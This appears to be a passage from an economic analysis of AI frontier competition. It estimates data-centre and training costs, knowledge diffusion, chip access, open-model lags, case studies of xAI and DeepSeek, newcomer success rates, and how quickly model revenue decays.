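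Most of the money goes on equipment that ages quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which uses a somewhat higher total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, attributes $30 billion of it to computing hardware. The annual cost therefore depends heavily on how long the hardware stays useful. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment. That figure rises to $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

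Newcomers can rent computing capacity instead of building it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. But renting enough to keep up is also expensive. Of the five American developers whose computing capacity Epoch AI estimates, xAI had the least at the end of 2025, equivalent to 615,000 H100 chips. Renting that many around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost about $11 billion a year.

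Renting and buying also put different amounts at risk. Suppose one entrant buys $1 billion of chips and another plans to spend $1 billion renting them over two years. If both give up after two years, the buyer can sell its chips for about $520 million, assuming they lose value at the 28 per cent a year used above, while the renter has nothing to sell. But if things go badly in the first three months, the renter may be able to stop after spending $125 million, while the buyer has already paid the full $1 billion. Whether the renter can stop early depends on its contract, and cloud companies often want customers to commit for years.

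xAI is the best evidence of how much a builder can recover. It built its Colossus data centres to train its own models, and SpaceX now rents part of them to competitors. Willison (2026) quotes the relevant passage of SpaceX's share prospectus, which the company filed in May 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months. Google rents capacity from SpaceX as well.

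The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* compares Anthropic's payments to SpaceX with the quarterly operating loss of SpaceX's AI business, which was $2.469 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX invested $12.7 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 and another $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Anthropic's rent would equal that total in a little over sixteen months, though SpaceX also has to pay for electricity and upkeep.

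This is encouraging for a prospective entrant with enough money to build data centres. xAI hasn't failed, and SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 when it signed the contract. But if SpaceX gave up on Grok, it would still own data centres that its rivals wanted. The rent doesn't recover xAI's sunk costs for researchers, electricity and the training of earlier models.

Either side can end the three-year contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on about $3.75 billion at any one time, not the roughly $45 billion that the full term would bring. Anthropic needed the capacity because demand for its models was growing quickly. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could leave within three months, when a new tenant would be hard to find. Tenants also face a risk, because a newcomer that rented chips from a rival developer on the same terms could lose them partway through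 a training run.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Reaching the frontier costs more every year, even though any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors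 catch up.

Estimates of this fall vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year and cites earlier work with results ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

All of these are prices for using a model, but an entrant also needs to know what it costs to train one. Better chips and more efficient designs lower both, but prices for users also fall when developers accept thinner margins. There is less evidence on training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, equivalent to about 18-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for a faster rate, although several of the capability levels in its data show a fall of 16- to 26-fold. The essay leaves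 out many proprietary models because their training compute is not public. Some of its starting points are models like Grok, which used a lot of compute for their performance and so make later progress look faster.

Suppose that training a frontier model costs $400 million today, and that each year the cost of the largest run doubles while the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls 18-fold. In a year, a newcomer could match today's best model for $22 million. But the incumbents would then be spending $800 million on a run and using the same more efficient methods, so their new model would be equivalent to 36 of today's runs. To keep up, the newcomer would also have to double its budget every year. One run a year for three years, starting at $400 million, would cost $2.8 billion for the final runs alone.

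People can cite very cheap models and very expensive ones as evidence for opposite views of entry. Arcee, an American start-up, says its whole 2025 range of models cost about $20 million, including salaries, computing and data. According to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026), the largest of these models, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Using so few at a time makes a model much cheaper to train than its total size suggests. Because the $20 million covers nearly everything the company spent, it is a fairer figure than most published training costs.

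Arcee was aiming below the frontier with Trinity, although the article's heading calls it a frontier model. Arcee's chief executive said the company was chasing GLM Flash, one of Z.ai's smaller models. Chinese models trail the leaders by seven months on average, and a company's small models trail its large ones, so Arcee was probably most of a year behind the frontier, or more. It has shown that a company can build a useful large model for $20 million, but nobody there seems to have thought that would be enough to match Anthropic or OpenAI.

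Mirendil spent even less. Mirendil (2026) announced that one researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. The agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, and the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust. According to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), that figure includes the agents' running costs, data processing and all the experiments. Mirendil used only public data and didn't distil another model.

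Mirendil tested Mirendil-Base by measuring how well it predicted each next fragment of code it had not seen in training. It scored 0.222, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 0.193 (lower is better). 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, reports that it came second on average across seven collections of code, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the base versions of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron. That is a remarkable result for one person, but the test covered only one skill, and Mirendil had not yet done any post-training. All the models in the comparison were also open-weight, and the best open-weight models are about three months behind the leaders. It is therefore unclear how far Mirendil-Base was from the frontier as a general-purpose model, which Mirendil wasn't trying to build. 字母榜 concluded that the barrier to training large models had not fallen by much.

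Magic, another American start-up, reports a still lower figure. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. A run costing about $4 million then beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. Each figure covers a single pre-training run and excludes the research that produced the method, which the company says took "a while". At OpenAI's ratio of research compute to final runs, the $4 million run would correspond to about $42 million of research compute, and a company that had to discover the method itself might have spent much more.

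If methods like these keep working at larger scales, they could lower the cost of reaching the frontier, not just of following it. A start-up whose training was ten times as efficient as the incumbents' could match a $700 million run for $70 million. Magic's claimed advantage, however, is over leading open-weight models, and outsiders don't know how efficient the closed ones are. Mirendil's approach will soon face a harder test, because the company was already training two larger versions of Mirendil-Base when it announced the model in October. One was 80 per cent complete and the other 19 per cent.

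## How likely a newcomer is to succeed

A newcomer that can pay these bills must still know how to use the chips, get enough of them at once, and finish before the incumbents have moved further ahead. Because it must do all three, a team with a 70 per cent chance at each would succeed only about one time in three. Each chance also depends on whether the newcomer wants to lead or would accept being a few months behind.

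### How know-how spreads

A newcomer can read the incumbents' papers, hire their staff, study open-weight models, or distil a stronger model by training on its outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far these methods can help a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Several companies are in that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

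Copying an idea narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a better algorithm halves the compute that everyone needs, a leader with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Published research often doesn't narrow the gap, because incumbents can use it too. DeepSeek, for example, published group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours the ones that score above the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second model to judge them. A competitor with ten times as many chips can use the same method.

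Staff also move in both directions between newcomers and incumbents, and the incumbents pay better. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. A start-up with famous founders can offer equity instead, which helps it hire a few dozen excellent people but probably not a thousand.

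Knowing that something can be done is sometimes enough for a newcomer to succeed at it. Google DeepMind published few details when it announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team already knew the problem was solvable, which removed a large part of the usual risk in research.

Distillation favours followers most clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also used R1's worked answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and from Meta. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1 itself. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 62.1 per cent against 71.5. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored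 only 28.9 per cent on AIME and 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. If the saving is threefold, a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute performs as though it had nearly a third.

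That estimate rests on patchy evidence, and the saving may not last. Distilled models tend to do better on popular tests than in general use, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model. The leaders could also keep their best models for themselves or chosen customers, and followers would then have to distill from older ones. Leaked know-how therefore raises a newcomer's chance of getting close to the frontier much more than its chance of leading.

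### Access to chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five American developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to others or was used for other work. In September Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five developers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range |
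|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. If new chips take three months to install, around 16 million were running worldwide, and the five had 38 per cent of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running, and the five had about half.

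The 90-day training run in the previous section needs about 160,000 chips, or one per cent of the world's supply. Enough chips exist, but a newcomer has to outbid those who already use them to recommend videos, generate images, run open-weight models and train the models of second-tier developers. In May Epoch AI reported that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30 per cent during the year. An increase of that size would raise the cost of a $700 million training run to $910 million.

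The chips must also come in one large, well-connected block. In 2026 SpaceX offered such a block for rent, the Colossus 1 data centre. It had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly twice what our hypothetical newcomer needs. Anthropic rented all of it, perhaps at well above the usual price. A newcomer that wanted it would have had to bid against Anthropic, whose revenue had tripled in three months.

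This kind of competition will probably get worse. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total has been tripling. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI started with a fifth of the total and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. They may well grow more slowly than that, since their suppliers would struggle to keep up. Chinese newcomers also face American export controls, although some get round these by renting chips abroad or smuggling them in.

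### Whether incumbents can copy in time

Sceptics of entry expect incumbents to copy a newcomer's better training method before the newcomer can build a comparable data centre. They add that if a method beats established methods on a small budget, it should do even better on a large one.

If the incumbents have ten units of computing power and the newcomer has one, a tenfold improvement in efficiency lets the newcomer match them. Once the incumbents copy the method, their ten units are worth a hundred, and the newcomer is again behind by a factor of ten.

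Reasoning models are the best-known case of a new method spreading. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and published little about how it trained the model. Google had a reasoning model by December, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic and xAI followed in February. All four caught up within six months, far less time than it takes to build a large data centre, so the sceptics are right about how quickly methods are copied.

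The episode doesn't test the rest of their argument, because the inventor was an incumbent. Copying the idea helped a newcomer make up for a large difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

Results since R1's release fit the sceptics' account better, at least on some tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time R1 came out. A new method seems to narrow the gap for a while, since everyone starts from the beginning and the early gains need little compute. Then the companies with more chips can take it further. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which used Artificial Analysis' ranking, found nearly the opposite. The gap peaked at almost ten months around December 2024, then shrank to between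 two and three and a half months in the first half of 2026.

The argument is weaker in assuming that the inventor has to build its own data center, because it could rent one. Anthropic started paying for Colossus in the same month the deal became public, and a start-up with a spectacular result might raise enough to do the same. But before its method leaked, it would have to find a block of chips that large and an investor willing to pay perhaps $1 billion a month. Keeping the method secret would give it more time, although OpenAI's silence about o1 gave it only a few months.

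Incumbents also have users, an advantage that a clever method doesn't remove. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. A newcomer has no such feedback until its model is good enough to attract users.

### How far behind the followers are

If copying works this well, some companies should stay close to the frontier without reaching it. Open-weight developers are the easiest of these to measure. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. This method gives the lags of about three months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo on 3 December 2026.

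Those figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. It was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's own service. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

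Measured gaps between models also depend on the tests used. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, so that 60 per cent of the index now rests on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped to 46 although the model hadn't changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

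Moonshot may have tuned its model to the old tests to some extent. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But the new index also gives more weight to scientific work, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak. It completed 34 per cent of a set of research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 63 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro did come first, with 67 per cent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line.

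Other estimates fall in between. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. I think three to six months is a fair range for the best Chinese open-weight models on general ability, with a longer lag on difficult scientific work.

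None of this measures how likely a particular newcomer is to get so close. The lag is measured for the best open-weight model at the time, and very few models ever hold that position. Of the 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 23 beat every open model before them. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, yet it is three months further behind. Something other than money accounts for the difference, perhaps know-how, or perhaps a lack of urgency at a company that already owns a large stake in Anthropic.

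### Eight attempts

The table gives the record of six start-ups and of two established firms that built models with money from other businesses. Lags in days are Raschka's figures, counted from the release of the weights. Funding totals for private companies are incomplete, so most are minimum figures with a date.

| Developer | Started | Money | Best result | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
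| xAI | 2023 | More than $30 billion by January 2026 | Ranked first for about a month in 2025 | Part of SpaceX; trains Grok and rents out chips |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | A hedge fund's profits; total not public | 130 days behind, with R1 | Still releases open-weight models |
| Moonshot | 2023 | More than $1 billion by the end of 2024 | 64 days behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Has the best open-weight model |
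| Mistral | 2023 | More than €2.5 billion by September 2025 | Roughly level with the original GPT-4 in July 2024 | Sells models to businesses, many of them European |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | About $3 billion by April 2025 | No ranked model | Began with a plan to sell nothing before superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | About $2 billion by July 2025 | No ranked model | Offers a service for adapting open-weight models |
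| Meta | 2023 (first Llama model) | Its own profits | 71 days behind, with Llama 3.1 | Its Muse model leads one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index |
| Amazon | 2023 (first large language models) | Its own profits | 175 days behind, with Ergo | Has the best American open-weight model |

### xAI

xAI is the only one of the eight to have led the field, and it did so mainly by buying chips. Its model Grok 4 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2025, within about two and a half years of the company's founding, and stayed there until OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month. Grok 4 had probably taken far more compute than GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both inefficient for their size. So xAI seems to have made up for weaker methods with a larger run, which is the reverse of what DeepSeek did.

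SpaceXAI couldn't hold its position at the frontier. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, scored 61. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two models, both from Anthropic, which scored 63 and 62. Its price was at least 60 per cent below the list prices of its closest rivals. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), but by late October the six highest-scoring models on the revised index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

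SpaceX had to disclose what this cost before selling shares to the public. The accounts need some care because its AI business includes advertising on X, Musk's social network. xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that because Musk controlled all of these companies, SpaceX restated its past results as if they had always been one.

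That business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary*. The loss alone is nearly thirteen times the $500 million our hypothetical entrant planned to spend, and it comes on top of the $12.7 billion SpaceX invested in AI infrastructure that year. Much of the revenue had little to do with Grok. Morningstar calculates in *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* that without X's older advertising business, AI brought in 6.7 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), subscriptions to X and Grok together brought in $365 million of new revenue in 2025, and the filing doesn't separate the two.

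SpaceX then began collecting rent for its chips. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $7.56 billion in the third. If Anthropic paid its full rate of $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of that quarter's revenue. Grok would have brought in less than the other half, because Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and SpaceX had bought the coding company Cursor.

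Morningstar takes the contract as evidence that the data centre is the valuable asset, not the model, because a company whose advantage lay in Grok would be unlikely to rent the servers behind it to a competitor. I think this goes a little too far. SpaceX rented out all of the older site but only part of Colossus 2, which it was planning to expand to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, and a developer with a good model can still have spare chips. But customers clearly value the chips more than Grok, and xAI has yet to pass the commercial test of success, though it has passed the technical one.

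xAI shows that a company started in 2023 could still reach first place. We can infer much less from its example about the chances of a newcomer with $500 million, because by the end of 2025 xAI had about a third of OpenAI's computing power, and its founder was the richest person in the world.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a better guide to what a newcomer can do with a smaller budget. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also ran. High-Flyer had used AI for trading and bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. So DeepSeek started with a cluster, a team that knew how to use it, and an owner who didn't need outside investors.

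DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, came close to GPT-4o, then the best general model OpenAI sold that didn't reason at length before answering. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite of four tests, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost $5.6 million. That figure excluded all earlier research and experiments, and the chips cost far more to buy, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project.

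R1 followed a month later. DeepSeek made it by training V3 with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. For an early version, DeepSeek supplied no examples of good reasoning, but the model still learned to write long chains of working and go back over its mistakes. By Raschka's measure, R1 came out 130 days behind the frontier, which is also the time since OpenAI had released its preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether anyone would still need so many chips.

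They did, DeepSeek included. DeepSeek took another fifteen months to release V4 Pro, in April 2026. Estimates of that model's lag vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives 2.2 months, the smallest gap in its records, because V4 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-5 gives eight months. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash shared the lead among models whose weights were already available, with 32 points on Artificial Analysis' revised index. That was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Flash is also DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line, so its score probably overstates how far behind the company is.

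DeepSeek has stayed within a few months of the frontier for two years with a fraction of the leaders' computing power, which very few people expected in 2023, but it hasn't overtaken them. This history fits well with Epoch AI's view that efficiency can offset part of a tenfold gap in compute, but not all. DeepSeek also had advantages that most newcomers lack, above all a patient owner who had already bought the chips.

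### The success rate

Under a strict definition, a newcomer succeeds if one of its models ranks first on a broad index of abilities, however briefly. Of the eight newcomers in the table, only xAI did this, a rate of 12.5 per cent. Under a loose definition, a newcomer succeeds if it releases a model at least as good as the best one available a year earlier. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and Amazon all qualify. Mistral is borderline, because it roughly matched the original GPT-4 sixteen months after GPT-4's release, when GPT-4 had still been the best model a year earlier. The rate is therefore five or six in eight, or 63 to 75 per cent.

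Eight cases are too few to support percentages like these. If they were a random sample of all possible newcomers, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), and six successes with 35 to 97 per cent. In the previous section, an entrant hoping to build a $20 billion company needed a 3.5, 15 or 36 per cent chance of success to break even, depending on how much research it had to pay for. All three figures lie inside the interval for one success. An investor therefore can't tell from this record whether entry is a good bet, even if $20 billion is the right prize.

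The rate is biased upwards because the eight are the companies that people still talk about. Inflection, Adept and Aleph Alpha also raised a great deal of money to build large models, never led the field, and have since given up the attempt or joined larger firms. Adding ten companies like them would bring the strict rate down to one in eighteen. Leaving out Anthropic, which was a newcomer in 2021 and now leads the field, biases the rate downwards. Including it as well as the ten gives two in nineteen, or about 11 per cent.

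Lists drawn up before the results were known are less open to this bias. In early 2025 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as part of a new group of laboratories that relied more on talent than on computing power. DeepSeek had already proved itself by then, and the other two still have no model on the rankings. In China, investors and journalists spoke in 2024 of six "AI tigers", start-ups that had raised large sums. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax still release models close behind the frontier. Baichuan turned to medicine, 01.AI stopped training the largest models, and StepFun has kept going with less attention. So about half of the six stayed close to the frontier, and none took first place on a broad index.

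A success rate of one half is high for well-funded start-ups in any industry, and I find it the most useful number for the loose definition of success. It comes from a country where export controls limited everyone's chips and American models were officially unavailable, so it may not apply to a start-up that competes with OpenAI for the same customers.

The cases are also not independent. Several of the successes in the table drew on the same published methods, and at least two of the companies have been accused of copying the same model. If the leading laboratories stopped selling access to their best systems, all of the followers might fall behind at the same time. Counting them as separate successes therefore makes the loose rate look more reliable than it is.

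The eight start-ups also had different budgets, and the chance of success depends on the budget. The only one to reach first place, xAI, spent far more than any other start-up in the table. Among those known to have raised between $1 billion and a few billion, the strict success rate is zero out of four. An investor who combines the whole table's 12.5 per cent success rate with the $500 million cost of a single training run is counting xAI's success but only a small fraction of its spending.

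Every company in the table that got within a year of the frontier had started by 2023. The two without a ranked model, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, started later. Thinking Machines may need more time, since it has had less than two years, about as long as DeepSeek took to reach R1. Safe Superintelligence never meant to release models on the way to superintelligence. The other explanation is that catching up has become harder. GPT-4, the model newcomers had to match in 2023, stayed in the lead for a year. Today's leading models are much more expensive, and the leader changes every few weeks.

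## What a successful newcomer would earn

Most of the examples so far have valued a successful newcomer at $20 billion. Whether that is too high or too low depends on how much revenue a frontier model brings in, what share of it the developer keeps as gross margin, and how long customers go on using the model. A model pays for itself if

revenue per year × gross margin × years in use > cost of development

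A model with revenue of $2 billion a year and a 50 per cent gross margin earns $500 million in gross profit in six months, which doesn't cover a $700 million final training run. If customers stay for a year, it earns $1 billion, which is enough to cover the run.

### Whether each model pays for itself

OpenAI and Anthropic spent years losing money, which seems discouraging for a newcomer. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have argued that the losses are misleading. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) describes their argument that each model earns enough to repay its own development, but the company loses money because it is already paying for a bigger successor.

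Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model in its first year. In the second year, that model earns $2 billion after the cost of serving customers, and the developer spends $4 billion on the next one. In the third year, the second model earns $8 billion and the developer spends $16 billion on a third. Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the company loses $1 billion, then $2 billion, then $8 billion, so its backers have to provide $11 billion over three years.

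A chain of shops can lose money in the same way while it expands, but if it stops expanding, its existing shops keep earning. A developer that stopped training new models would soon be selling an outdated one, so it can't collect its profits just by skipping the next model.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, using public reporting on OpenAI's finances. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted all its revenue between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December. Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion. That gives a gross margin of roughly 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 25 to 45. Software companies usually have gross margins of 60 to 80 per cent.

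Other costs took most of what was left. Staff outside research cost about $1 billion, sales and marketing $0.5 billion, and offices, lawyers and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research, and it also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate deal. Sevilla and colleagues published the study in January 2026, then raised their estimate of serving costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs in March.

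They then compared the $2 billion gross profit with the about $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back that sum, but OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

The comparison is rough because the $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research in those months, including work for other products, but leaves out everything before April 2025, such as the earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 built on. The serving costs also include free users, who used 40 to 50 per cent of the computing. If we treat free service as advertising and leave it out, gross profit rises to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion. So GPT-5 probably didn't repay its own development while it was OpenAI's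 main model, and Amodei's and Altman's argument fails in the one case that outsiders have examined closely.

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. Even a loss-making model shows progress, which attracts customers and investors, and much of the research behind it will help with later models. Investors in fast-growing companies also tolerate losses for a long time. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year, and it could earn more from businesses and advertising (between $2 billion and $15 billion a year from advertising, by the researchers' estimate) and spend less on running its models.

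These are good reasons for an incumbent to carry on, but a newcomer can rely on them only if it also has the money to build the next model. Uber's losses were also small by the standards of frontier AI. OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and at that rate it would take a little over two years to spend more than Uber lost in total.

### How quickly customers leave

GPT-5 is a single model, and OpenAI decided when to replace it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers abandon models in general. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major laboratory and switch between them by changing a single line of text. OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes every week. The researchers combined this with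 list prices to estimate weekly revenue for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

A version here is one fixed set of weights. It doesn't wear out, so if its share of revenue falls, customers have usually found something better. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at launch. They measured from four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt each one. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and 96 per cent within a year.

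The study attributes about four fifths of the loss to newer, more capable versions that rival developers released at similar prices. The developer's own newer versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. These shares don't add up to exactly 100 per cent because they come from different models of demand. Price cuts on existing models accounted for almost nothing, since developers rarely changed a version's price after launch.

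Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a formula:

yearly fall in log share = sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × rivals' yearly gain in capability

The unit of capability here is one standard deviation across the models on sale. The sensitivity of market share to capability is 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times its share, other things being equal. Rivals improve by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. For a typical frontier version, with 1.6 per cent of the market, the formula gives a yearly fall of 2.78 in the logarithm of its share, which is a 94 per cent loss of share. A developer with 27 per cent of the market that stopped releasing models would lose 87 per cent of its share in a year.

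Customers leave at different speeds depending on what they use the model for. In programming, which makes up half the classified traffic, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes about seven months, and in translation the study found no decline over the first year. A newcomer could seek out customers who care less about having the best model. But translation makes up less than one per cent of the traffic, so a newcomer that wants a large business will probably have to compete in programming, where it would lose customers fastest.

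### Why revenue can hold up while share collapses

A model can lose nine tenths of its market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. In the study, 28 frontier versions were still on sale a year after they arrived. Their share of the text processed had fallen by 91 per cent, but total revenue on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold in the meantime, so the median version was earning only 8 per cent less than before.

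That is probably too optimistic for the industry as a whole, because OpenRouter has been growing faster than the large developers' own revenue. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total sales. Steady revenue also wouldn't be enough for a newcomer that wants to stay at the frontier, because its rivals would be sharing the revenue of a market several times larger and could spend it on training.

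OpenRouter's customers are also unusually quick to switch models. They are mostly software developers who chose the marketplace because it makes switching easy. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to move more slowly because they have to test a new model in their own systems first. The data also leave out people who use the ChatGPT and Claude apps. The company behind each app usually changes the default model on release day, so an old version loses its users at least as fast as on OpenRouter, but the company keeps them.

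This bias has an upside for a newcomer, since the customers it can win are the ones who switch easily. On OpenRouter, a new frontier version typically joins the ten most-used models within an application about a week after it appears. But most of these customers will leave just as easily when the next model comes out.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version with a 60 per cent gross margin can pay for itself only if its annualised revenue reaches 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of launch. To repay a $700 million final run, it would need about $2 billion in annualised revenue, or about $4 billion with a 30 per cent margin like GPT-5's. Repaying $3.1 billion of research compute, including the final run, would take $8 billion to $10 billion even with a 60 per cent margin.

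xAI shows how hard this is for a newcomer. Grok 4 ranked first for about a month, yet the $365 million of new subscription revenue from X and Grok in 2025 was only about half of what the model may have cost to train.

### What outlasts a version

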